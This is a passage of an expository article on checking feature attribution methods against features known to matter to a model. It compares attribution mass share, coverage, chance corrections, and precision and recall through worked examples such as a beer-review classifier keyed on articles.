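# Checking feature attributions against known important features: attribution mass, precision and recall

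## What is being checked, and against what?

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. Developers use attributions to check whether a model relies on the right features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) describes a typical case, in which a network learns to detect cancer from X-ray images taken at a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre's images show cancer far more often, and they have a small timestamp watermark in the top-left corner. The network can do well on this data by detecting the watermark, but its accuracy will then fall sharply at any hospital whose images lack it.

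A developer who already suspected the watermark would not need an attribution and could compare the network's predictions on each image with and without the mark. But nobody can list in advance every artefact that a data set may contain. So the developer computes attributions for a number of images, looks at where the high scores are, and worries if they are in the corner.

This can work well. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier in effect detected snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards,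 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanations helped because they pointed to the snow, and Ribeiro and colleagues knew this was right because they had put the snow there. The developer with the X-rays doesn't know what the right answer is. If the map highlights the lungs but not the corner, the network may be ignoring the watermark, or the attribution method may have missed it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that none of the empirical tests they could think of separated a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method. One solution is to try the method first on a model whose important features are already known, and measure how well the attribution matches them. Julie Shah, one of Zhou's co-authors, argued in MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* that people need to calibrate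 their trust in explanations just as they do their trust in models.

### Features and scores

A feature is whatever unit of the input the explanation uses. In text it is usually a word, and in an image it may be a single pixel or a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. The number of features in an input is *D*. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 features if each pixel is one, and a short review has perhaps a hundred if each word is one.

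An attribution score is the number an explanation method gives one feature, often with a sign. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache support the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Zhou and colleagues measure importance by the absolute value, so strong evidence against a prediction counts as much as strong evidence for it.

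Eight sources of scores recur in the experiments:

- Gradient: a pixel's score is the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, or how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change there. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew such maps for image classifiers.
- SmoothGrad: add random noise to the image many times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy and average the maps, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed in *SmoothGrad*.
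- Integrated gradients: go in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, average the gradients met on the way, and multiply by how far each feature has moved. Sundararajan and colleagues designed the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): hand the output score back through the network, each neuron dividing its share among its inputs roughly in proportion to what they contributed. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer.
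- Grad-CAM: take the last convolutional layer's feature maps, which are grids of where the network found some pattern, weight each by its average gradient, add them and keep the positive part. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtained coarse heat maps this way, of 14 by 14 cells for two common networks.
- LIME: delete random words or grey out random patches, record the model's output each time, and fit a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that stay close to the original. The coefficients are the scores. This is the method behind the snow experiment.
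- SHAP: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected output moves as each arrives, and average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players; in practice programs approximate it.
- Attention weights: many text models give every word a weight, with the weights summing to one, and represent the sentence by the weighted average of its words. Reading those weights as importance costs nothing extra.

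Engineers introduced attention to improve models' performance, and researchers dispute whether it also explains the models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often had no correlation with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how one defines explanation, and that the alternative weights did badly on a simple diagnostic. Zhou and colleagues attribute the stalemate to a lack of ground truth, since each side had to propose its own criterion without knowing which words mattered.

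Even methods built for feature attribution can give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model multiplies two numbers. To explain the output at (1, 1), integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives each number a score of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1. Both calculations are correct. The second baseline already sets the first number to 1, so only the change in the second number is left to explain.

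There is usually no single correct list of scores to compare an attribution with. A check against known features tests only whether the scores land on features the model uses. Zhou and colleagues observe that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, but that under both definitions an explanation is bad if it highlights features the model ignores completely.

Sundararajan and colleagues give perhaps the simplest possible example of a gradient missing an important feature. Their model has one input, *x*, and its output is 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so at *x* = 2 the gradient is zero and the model's only feature gets a score of zero. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity to tiny changes, but a developer who uses it to look for a watermark also assumes that sensitivity indicates importance, and here that assumption fails.

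### Scoring every feature or selecting some

All eight methods can give every feature a score. Other explanations only select features, without scoring them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat the two forms together because people routinely turn the first into the second, most often by keeping the *k* features with the highest scores, which gives a top-*k* explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues cut the list short because no user can take in hundreds of weights, and they showed their human subjects six words per document. The shortened list no longer distinguishes a word with nearly all of the score from one that barely made the cut.

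A model can also make the selection itself. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The first, the rationale selector, marks each word of a text as in or out, and the second, the classifier, makes its prediction from the selected words alone. The selector is trained without labels for the right words, to make a selection that is short but still sufficient for the prediction. Here *k* is an outcome of training. The classifier cannot have used a word outside the selection, though it may well have ignored some of the words inside it.

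For either kind of selection, the comparison needs two sets. The known set, *C*, contains the *c* features known to matter to the model. The selected set, *S*, contains the *k* features that the explanation highlights. The number of hits, *h*, is the number of features in both sets, so it cannot exceed the smaller of *k* and *c*. An explanation that scores every feature has no *S* until someone applies a cutoff, but one can still measure how much of its total score falls inside *C*.

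### Faithful or merely plausible

What the comparison measures depends on where *C* comes from. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A watermark in the corner of an X-ray is an implausible reason for a diagnosis, but an attribution that highlights it may be faithful, because the model may have relied on it. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with what the model did.

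They also show that the two can differ widely without anyone noticing. An explanation system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve. The system would then succeed in a study that measured user performance, although its highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning.

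Real evaluations have relied on plausibility because they had nothing better to check against. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradient maps, noting that no ground truth existed for a quantitative test. They acknowledged that the network might be using the scattered pixels in a noisy map, in which case smoothing would remove true information. In text, researchers often ask annotators to mark the words that justify a label and then score explanations against the marks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classifies this as plausibility but describes the marked words as possible "ground-truth" explanations. That term can confuse readers, because the marks show the annotators' reasons for the label, and the model may have based its prediction on something else.

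Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a third practice, drawing a box around the object in a photograph and computing the percentage of the attribution that falls inside it. In their image of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. Scoring against the box counts those pixels as a mistake, even though they are correct if the network recognises the butterfly partly by the leaf.

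The calculation in that last case is the same as with a known set. The score measures plausibility if *C* contains the features that people expect, and faithfulness if it contains the features that the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against human judgement of explanations in any test of faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject human-provided gold labels, because these reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do. A known set avoids this objection only if it records what the model does, which experimenters have to ensure, for instance by planting a feature in the data or choosing a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues used simple models in 2016, with classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any prediction. LIME's ten-word explanations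 recovered over 90% of the words those classifiers used.

Some tests of faithfulness don't need a known set of important features. The most common one deletes the highest-scoring features and checks whether the prediction changes. Such tests examine the model rather than people's reactions to the explanation, but their results are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs yes if either of two signals is present. When both are present, deleting one changes nothing, so the test wrongly marks that signal as useless. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that with images, the output may drop simply because the network was never trained on pictures with missing regions. Shanklin and colleagues compared three established criteria of this general type and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. When the important features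 are already known, a developer doesn't have to infer them from how the output changes.

### A hundred-word review

To compare the metrics, suppose a model labels a 100-word beer review positive or negative. The label is determined by the review's eight articles, which are all "the" if the review is positive and all "a" if it is negative. Zhou and colleagues built a data set on this pattern, in which articles made up 7.9% of all words. A person asked to justify the label would mark "delicious" or "stale" rather than "the", so plausibility doesn't help here. Any one article is enough to determine the label, so suppose also that the model uses all eight. The review then has *D* = 100 words, of which the model uses *c* = 8.

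Four explanations of the model's prediction are on offer.

| Explanation | What it highlights | *k* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | all 100 words | 100 | 8 |
| Explanation B | one article | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation C | seven articles and three other words | 10 | 7 |
| Explanation D | scores for all words: 0.90 on one article, 0 on the other seven, 0.10 spread evenly over the 92 remaining words | no cut yet | no cut yet |

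Explanation A would be the same for any model and any review. Explanation B contains nothing false, but a developer might think the word is just a quirk of this review. Explanation C comes closest to showing the pattern, but it includes three irrelevant words and leaves out one article.

Explanation D's scores add up to 1, and each of the 92 irrelevant words receives about 0.001. The seven neglected articles receive even less, so if a developer sorted the words from highest to lowest score, those seven would come last. On a heat map, explanation D would look almost exactly like explanation B, with one bright word and 99 dark ones.

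## When does attribution mass reward highlighting everything?

An obvious way to score explanation D is to measure how much of its attribution landed on the right words. The attribution mass of a set of features is the sum of their absolute scores. The mass share is the mass on the known set divided by the mass on all the features:

mass share = (sum of |*s*ᵢ| over the *c* features in *C*) / (sum of |*s*ᵢ| over all *D* features)

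Here *s*ᵢ is the attribution score of feature *i*. Explanation D puts 0.90 of its total on one article, so its mass share is 0.90. Zhou and colleagues call the mass share Attr%. They expect it to be close to 1 for a correct explanation, because *C* contains every feature the model uses.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses the same ratio for images and calls it relevance mass accuracy. The model receives a picture of three to ten geometric objects and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is. For that question, *C* is the set of pixels that show the sphere. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) calls the ratio SCH and pairs it with a count of how many of the highest-scoring pixels lie in *C*, because the count ignores how high the scores are.

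Explanations A, B and C only select words, so to compute their mass shares, we can give every selected word a score of 1 and every other word 0. Explanation C then has seven of its ten units of mass on articles, a share of 0.70.

Coverage is a separate measure of how fully an explanation highlights the known set, whatever else it highlights. For a selection, coverage is the fraction of *C* that the explanation selects. For scores, *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scales them to lie between −1 and 1 and averages their absolute values over *C*. It calls the result soft recall and the mass share soft precision. If we scale explanation D so that its highest score is 1, one article scores 1 and the other seven score 0, so D's coverage is 1/8.

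| Explanation | Mass on *C* | Total mass | Mass share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all 100 words) | 8 | 100 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| B (one article) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| C (seven articles, three other words) | 7 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| D (0.90 on one article) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.125 |

### Selecting every feature

Zhou and colleagues argue that Attr% is unsuitable for explanations that select features. They write that highlighting the important features, which they express as Attr% = 1, is easily "hackable" by selecting all the features. They therefore use precision and recall for these explanations instead. They kept the "hackable" sentence in the published conference version.

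By their own formula, though, selecting everything gives an Attr% of *c*/*D*, not 1. For the beer review, that is 0.08. When all the selected features have equal scores, the mass share is *h*/*k*, which reaches 1 only if nothing outside *C* is selected. If explanation C added the article it missed, its share would rise from 7/10 to 8/11, or 0.73. If it added another irrelevant word instead, its share would fall to 7/11, or 0.64, and adding every word in the review would lower it to 0.08. Zhou and colleagues' own plots are consistent with this calculation, since they show the expected result for a random map as a diagonal line, on which the share equals the fraction of the image that *C* occupies.

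Their objection does hold for coverage. Explanation A has full coverage, and adding a word to a selection can never reduce its coverage. The objection also holds for unnormalised mass, which is only the numerator of the fraction. Going from explanation C to explanation A raises the mass on *C* from 7 to 8, and the 90 extra words do nothing to lower it. Unnormalised mass also has a problem when the scores are free to vary, because multiplying them all by ten multiplies the result by ten. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) uses it to break ties between maps with equal mass shares when ranking them for display.

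Zhou and colleagues were most likely thinking of coverage and put the wrong formula in the parenthesis. Using two metrics for selected sets was still sensible, because the mass share of a selection with equal scores equals its precision, and selecting a single word can give perfect precision.

### Highlighting almost nothing

Explanation B gets the highest possible mass share for finding only one of the eight important words, and explanation D, which also finds only one, gets 0.90. The formula sums the scores in *C*, so their distribution within *C* doesn't affect the share. An explanation that put 0.1125 on each of the eight articles would also have a share of 0.90, but it would show the developer the whole pattern.

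Arras and colleagues wanted their metric to behave this way. They point out that a classifier may rely on only part of an object, in which case a metric that favours maps covering the object's whole surface would penalise a correct explanation. Their metric assumes only that most of the relevance lies somewhere on the object. This seems reasonable if all we know is that the model uses something inside *C*. A network could probably tell that a sphere is cyan from a small patch of it, so an attribution need not highlight the rest.

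It is less reasonable if the model is known to use all of *C*, as we assumed for the beer review. Zhang and colleagues built such a case by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of each of several colours and outputs the most common colour. Adding or removing any pixel in the known set changes the output, and every such pixel has the same effect, so an attribution that leaves some of them out is incomplete. They therefore combine the mass share with coverage by taking their harmonic mean (the F1 score), and require at least 0.5 to pass. Explanation A gets 0.15, B and D both get 0.22, and C gets 0.78, so only explanation C would pass.

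This doesn't remove every problem, because both quantities are sensitive to extreme scores. Suppose an explanation highlights nine words, giving all eight articles a score of 1 and one irrelevant word a score of 8. Eight of the nine words are correct, but the mass share is only 8/16, or 0.50, and the coverage is only 0.125, because scaling reduces each article's score to 1/8. Arras and colleagues found that mass scores generally varied more from picture to picture than scores based only on how the pixels rank, which they attribute to a few pixels with very high values.

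### Large known sets

In the review, highlighting everything has a mass share of only 0.08 because articles are rare. For an image, a uniform map, which gives every pixel the same score, has a share of 0.40 if *C* covers 40% of the image and 0.95 if *C* covers 95%. In the second case, it scores higher than an explanation with a share of 0.90. In general, highlighting everything scores higher than an explanation whenever *c*/*D* is larger than that explanation's share.

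Known sets this large occur in practice. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) used the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in two standard photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. A box is not strictly a known set, but the paper checked that hiding the object reduced the network's output more than hiding the background did. As a baseline, it computed the share for a uniform map, which averaged 0.322 on PASCAL VOC and 0.547 on ImageNet, where the objects fill more of the picture. The best attribution method on ImageNet averaged 0.714, only 0.167 above the baseline.

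The baseline also depends on the choice of photographs. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues kept only the ImageNet objects whose boxes covered at most a quarter of the picture, the uniform map's average fell from 0.547 to 0.128. When the boxes covered more than half of the picture, all the methods converged towards a perfect score, so such photographs are of little use for comparing methods.

Some current software still reports the uncorrected share. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a package that generates artificial time series, each with a pattern inserted in a known window, and scores attributions against that window. In the worked example, the window takes up 30% of the series, so a flat attribution would have a mass share of 0.30. The package can normalise two of its ranking metrics for window size, but the paper describes no such option for the mass share, so users would have to calculate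 the 0.30 baseline themselves.

### Correcting for chance

There are two simple ways to account for the size of *C*. Both start from the chance level, which is *c*/*D* for a uniform map.

The first is to divide the share by *c*/*D*, which expresses it as a multiple of chance. Kohlbrenner and colleagues do this in a size-weighted version of their metric, which gives the uniform map a score of 1 on both collections. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) study networks that estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat from ultrasound videos. Doctors define this quantity from just two frames, but the attribution showed no preference for them. The mass on those frames was 0.985 times what a uniform spread over the video would give.

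The second correction subtracts the chance level and rescales:

corrected share = (share − *c*/*D*) / (1 − *c*/*D*)

A uniform map now scores 0, and a map with all its mass on *C* scores 1. Han and Kim note that statisticians have long used the same operation in the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings of the same items agree, but that it is not standard for attribution maps in medical imaging.

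If a fraction *q* of a map's total mass comes from a perfect map and the rest from a uniform one, the mixture's share is *q* + (1 − *q*) × *c*/*D*. Solving for *q* gives the formula above, so an explanation with a corrected share of 0.89 scores the same as a mixture with 89% of its mass from the perfect map and 11% from the uniform one.

The table shows both corrections for the review and for an image in which *C* covers 40% of the pixels. The share of 0.69 is the average Zhou and colleagues measured for SHAP, the best of the five methods they tested on images. The known regions in their tests covered an average of 40% of the image.

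| Case | Share | Chance (*c*/*D*) | Share ÷ chance | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, uniform map (A) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Review, explanation C | 0.70 | 0.08 | 8.75 | 0.67 |
| Review, explanation D | 0.90 | 0.08 | 11.25 | 0.89 |
| Review, all mass on articles (B) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 12.50 | 1.00 |
| Image, uniform map | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Image, SHAP's average | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1.73 | 0.48 |
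| Image, all mass on *C* | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The two corrections differ most in how they treat the size of *C*. The highest possible value of the first is *D*/*c*, which is 12.5 for the review but only 2.5 for the image. A poor explanation of the review, with a share of 0.24, would therefore score 3.0, higher than a perfect explanation of the image. As a result, an average over many inputs depends mostly on the inputs with small known sets. Kohlbrenner and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because small objects are harder to locate. Weighting by size changed some of their rankings. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network) had a higher average share than one version of LRP, 0.710 against 0.690, but a lower average after weighting, 1.64 against 1.70.

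The choice of correction can also reverse a comparison between groups of patients. Han and Kim scored one of their networks on adults and on children by the fraction of the highlighted area that fell inside the left ventricle, as outlined by an expert. This counts area rather than mass, but the corrections work in the same way. Children scored higher relative to chance, at 4.71 times chance compared with 4.20 for adults. The chance levels were 0.124 for children and 0.164 for adults, so the overlaps themselves were about 0.58 and 0.69. The second correction puts adults ahead, with about 0.63 compared with 0.53 for children. Han and Kim also tested how much the network relied on the ventricle by replacing it with scrambled pixels. In adults, this moved the prediction 6.0 times as much as replacing a control region of the same size, and in children 3.4 times as much. This test ranks adults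 higher, as the second correction does, but two groups are far too few to settle which correction is better.

Any correction should be applied to each input before averaging. The best average share on ImageNet, 0.714, is 1.3 times the uniform map's average of 0.547, but when Kohlbrenner and colleagues weighted each image by its own box size before averaging, the best result was 1.9.

Both corrections can mislead if *c*/*D* is the wrong chance level. If a method ignores the model and places its mass without regard to position, each feature gets 1/*D* of the mass on average, and *C* gets *c*/*D*, however patchy the individual maps are. But real maps often favour certain positions, and so do real known sets, for example because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Suppose an image has 10 by 10 patches and *C* is the central block of 16. A map that spreads its mass evenly over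 the central 36 patches has a share of 16/36, or 0.44, even if it uses no information about the model. Its corrected share would be 0.34, which could be mistaken for modest skill.

One solution is to measure the chance level. Han and Kim generated random maps, processed and scored them in the same way as the real ones, and took the mean. Their processing includes a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, in which a cell counts as part of the ventricle if more than 20% of it lies inside the outline, so the area of the original outline would give a misleading chance level. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compares every map with three controls that don't use the model: random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges of the image. In a pixel-by-pixel test of how well maps located the edited part of a photograph, the best map only matched the blob.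 In the example with 100 patches, replacing *c*/*D* in the correction with the blob's share of 0.44 would correctly give the blob a score of 0.

Correcting for chance doesn't fix the problem when the model doesn't use *C*. For another of Han and Kim's networks, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the region that the attribution highlighted made a real difference to the prediction in 62% of cases. In those cases, the attribution's overlap with the ventricle was still 3.39 times chance.

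### Signs, empty maps and squares

Two researchers can compute different mass shares from the same attribution and the same known set, because each has to decide what counts as mass.

Anyone computing attribution mass first has to decide how to treat negative scores. Suppose a flu model uses two features, sneezing and the absence of fatigue, and an attribution gives them scores of +5 and −4, plus +1 to an irrelevant feature. With absolute values, the two known features' share of the mass is 9/10, or 0.90. Counting only positive scores, it is 5/6, or 0.83. If we add the scores with their signs, the two known features nearly cancel and the result is 1/2. This signed ratio isn't really a share, because it can exceed 1 or be undefined. If the irrelevant feature had a score of −0.5 instead, the ratio would be 1/0.5, or 2, and at −1 it would involve dividing by zero.

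Nobody seems to recommend summing signed scores, but using absolute values and counting only positive scores are both common. Zhou and colleagues use absolute values. So does *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), on the grounds that its test concerns where the attribution falls, not its direction. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, Kuturin and colleagues and *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* count only positive scores, which makes sense if the question is what supported the prediction. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) introduced a software library of more than 30 metrics for explanations. The library's project page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, lists the metrics of Kohlbrenner and colleagues and of Arras and colleagues separately, but describes both as the positive attribution inside the target divided by all the positive attribution.

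Taking absolute values can hide attributions with the wrong sign. In Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting network, pixels of the most common colour support the answer and pixels of the other colours count against it, so the correct sign is known for every important pixel. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, passed their test when they ignored signs. It failed on both the positive and the negative attributions when they scored these separately, because it gave a mixture of positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colours. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether a network uses a watermark, but it would badly mislead one who wants to know whether the watermark pushed the prediction towards cancer or away from it.

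The second decision is how to score maps with no mass. Grad-CAM discards negative values, which sometimes leaves nothing, and the share is then zero divided by zero. Arras and colleagues left such cases out of their analysis. *Attribution Through the Decoder* adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so that an empty map scores 0. If a method produces empty maps for 20 images out of 100 and averages a share of 0.90 on the rest, its overall average is 0.90 when empty maps are left out and 0.72 when they score 0.

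The third decision is whether to transform the scores. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the share, but adding the same number to every score does. If an explanation gives each of the eight articles a score of 1 and the other 92 words 0, its share is a perfect 1. Adding 0.1 to every score brings the articles' total to 8.8 and the other words' total to 9.2, so the share falls to 0.49. On a heat map, the articles would still stand out clearly against a faint background.

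Squaring the scores has the opposite effect when the highest scores belong to important features. Suppose one important feature has a score of 3 and three unimportant features have 1 each. The mass share is 3/6, or 0.50. Squaring the scores raises it to 9/12, or 0.75, and cubing them raises it to 27/30, or 0.90. The higher the power, the closer the share gets to 1 if the top feature is in *C*, and to 0 if it isn't. Squaring would raise explanation D's share from 0.90 to 0.9999, although D would still ignore seven of the eight articles.

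People do square scores in practice. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so most methods produce three scores for each pixel, which Arras and colleagues had to combine into one. They tried ten ways and reported the one that gave each method its best result. For the mass share, the best options generally involved summing the squares of the three scores. For their other metric, which uses only the order of the pixels, taking the largest absolute value worked best. Hedström and colleagues warn that results can be highly sensitive to how a metric is set up. Squaring alone can move a method's mass share from 0.50 to 0.75. Squaring can't change which *k* features have the highest absolute scores, so a metric that depends only on which features those are would give the same result before and after.

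## How do precision and recall over a selected set avoid this?

Precision and recall depend only on which features an explanation selects. Both start from the number of hits, *h*:

precision = *h*/*k*

recall = *h*/*c*

Precision is the fraction of the selected features that the model uses. Recall is the fraction of the features the model uses that the explanation selects. Zhou and colleagues borrowed both measures from information retrieval, where irrelevant results lower a search engine's precision and relevant pages it fails to return lower its recall.

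| Explanation | *k* | *h* | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all 100 words) | 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| B (one article) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| C (seven articles, three other words) | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.875 |

These equal the mass shares and coverages of the three explanations, because on a selected set the mass share is precision and coverage is recall. Precision alone therefore has the same problem as the mass share, and reporting recall with it avoids that problem.

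Explanation A selects every feature, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is only *c*/*D*. Explanation B has perfect precision, but its recall is only 1/*c* because it selects just one of the known features. Precision and recall are both 1 only if the selected set is exactly the known set.

This works less well when the known set is large. If *C* covers 95% of an image, selecting every pixel gives a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, and neither score looks suspicious. Precision and recall therefore need to be compared with a chance level, just as the mass share does.

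### Hits and chance

Multiplying precision by *k* gives the number of hits, and so does multiplying recall by *c*:

precision × *k* = recall × *c* = *h*

For explanation C, precision times *k* is 0.70 × 10 = 7, and recall times *c* is 0.875 × 8 = 7. If two explanations of the same prediction select the same number of features, the one with higher precision must also have higher recall. The second measure therefore helps the comparison only when the selections differ in size, as those of A and B do. The identity also implies that precision can't exceed *c*/*k* and recall can't exceed *k*/*c*. Explanation C selects ten words when there are only eight articles, so this choice of *k* limits its precision to at most 0.80, however good the explanation is.

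If an explanation picks *k* features at random, each has a probability of *c*/*D* of being in the known set, so the expected number of hits is *kc*/*D*. Dividing by *k* gives an expected precision of *c*/*D*, and dividing by *c* gives an expected recall of *k*/*D*. Ten random words from the review would have an expected precision of 0.08 and recall of 0.10. Explanation A selects all 100 words, as any random selection of 100 would, so it scores exactly at chance on both.

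Dividing precision by its chance level, *c*/*D*, gives *hD*/(*kc*), and dividing recall by its chance level, *k*/*D*, gives the same number. That number is 1 for explanation A, 12.5 for B and 8.75 for C, so it ranks B first again. A developer who wants to show that an explanation beats chance should report the chance levels beside precision and recall instead of dividing by them.

Expected values also don't show how easily a small selection can score well by luck. A single word chosen at random has an 8% chance of being an article, which would give a precision of 1. Ten words chosen at random include at least seven of the eight articles about once in 17 million attempts. On one review, explanation C is therefore much stronger evidence that the method works than explanation B is, although B's score is a larger multiple of the score expected by chance.

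### An early test that used recall alone

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues measured LIME's recall of the words that simple classifiers used. The classifiers were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, from which anyone can read off the words used. They were trained on reviews of books and DVDs, with 2,000 reviews of each kind, 400 of them kept for testing. For each test review, the researchers computed the fraction of the words the classifier used that an explanation of at most ten words recovered, then averaged over the reviews. Average recall was over 90% for both types of classifier on both data sets.

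They compared LIME with three alternatives. The first picked ten words at random. The second, called Parzen, approximated the whole classifier with a smoother model and took the ten words with the largest gradients. Its recall was low overall, probably because a single smooth model poorly approximates a classifier with so many inputs. The third, a greedy procedure, repeatedly removed the word that contributed most to the predicted class until the prediction changed or it had removed ten words. It did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect.

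Recall alone was a reasonable way to compare LIME, Parzen and the random picks. All three had the same *k*, so precision would have ranked them in the same order on any given review. None could get full recall by selecting every word, unless a review had ten or fewer different words. For a review with 100 different words, the random picks would have an expected recall of 0.10, far below LIME's. Precision would also have been low for reasons unrelated to the explanations. If a classifier used only four words of a review, even a ten-word explanation that included all four would have a precision of 0.40.

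The greedy procedure, however, could stop early. Suppose a classifier used eight words, and its prediction changed after the procedure had removed two of them. The explanation would contain only those two words, giving it a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. An explanation with two correct words and eight wrong ones would have the same recall, but a precision of 0.20. Ribeiro and colleagues reported no precision for this test, so their results don't show whether the greedy procedure picked the wrong words or too few.

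A recall above 90% also doesn't show how many of LIME's ten words the classifier ignored. LIME may have given those words weights close to zero, but recall doesn't depend on the weights.

### Precision and recall for scores

To compute precision and recall for an explanation that scores every feature, someone has to either choose a cutoff or change the formulas. Zhang and colleagues changed the formulas:

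soft precision = (sum of |*a*ᵢ*g*ᵢ|) / (sum of |*a*ᵢ|)

soft recall = (sum of |*a*ᵢ*g*ᵢ|) / (sum of |*g*ᵢ|)

Here *a*ᵢ is the rescaled attribution score of feature *i*. The correct value *g*ᵢ is 1 if the feature supports the prediction, −1 if it counts against the prediction and 0 if the model doesn't use it. Since |*g*ᵢ| is always 0 or 1, the numerator is the attribution mass on the known set, and the denominator of soft recall is *c*. If every score is also 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to *h*/*k* and *h*/*c*.

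Zhang and colleagues rescale the scores by dividing each positive score by the largest positive score, and each negative score by the absolute value of the most negative one. If a map gives every feature the same positive score, every rescaled score is 1. Its soft recall is then 1 and its soft precision is *c*/*D*, the same as for explanation A.

Rescaling positive and negative scores separately can inflate small scores of one sign. Suppose an explanation gives an important feature a score of +10 and an unimportant one a score of −0.1. The important feature has 99% of the attribution mass, but after rescaling, the scores are 1 and −1, and the soft precision is only 0.50. Soft precision equals the mass share of the original scores when they all have the same sign, but a little negative noise can make the two values very different.

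Soft recall also assumes that all the known features matter equally. For example, if a model adds up four features that contribute 4, 2, 1 and 1 to its output, an ideal attribution would give them exactly these scores. Rescaling turns the scores into 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the soft recall is 0.50. A map that wrongly gave all four features the same score would get 1. This doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' test, because every important pixel in their networks counts equally. For a trained network, a soft recall of 0.50 could mean that the explanation missed half of the features or that some features matter more than others.

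Another way to handle scores is to try every cutoff. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) does this for artificial time series with patterns at known positions. It uses each distinct score as a threshold, from highest to lowest, computes precision and recall at each one, and reports the area under the resulting curve. Explanation D, which put 0.90 of its mass on one article, would start with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125. The next threshold would add all 92 irrelevant words, lowering precision to 1/93 without raising recall, a drop that is not reflected in its soft precision of 0.90.

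### Combining the two numbers

People who want to rank methods usually want one number. The plain average of precision and recall is a poor choice, because it lets a perfect score on one make up for a very low score on the other. Explanation A would get 0.54 and explanation B 0.56. The F1 score avoids this, because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*h* / (*k* + *c*)

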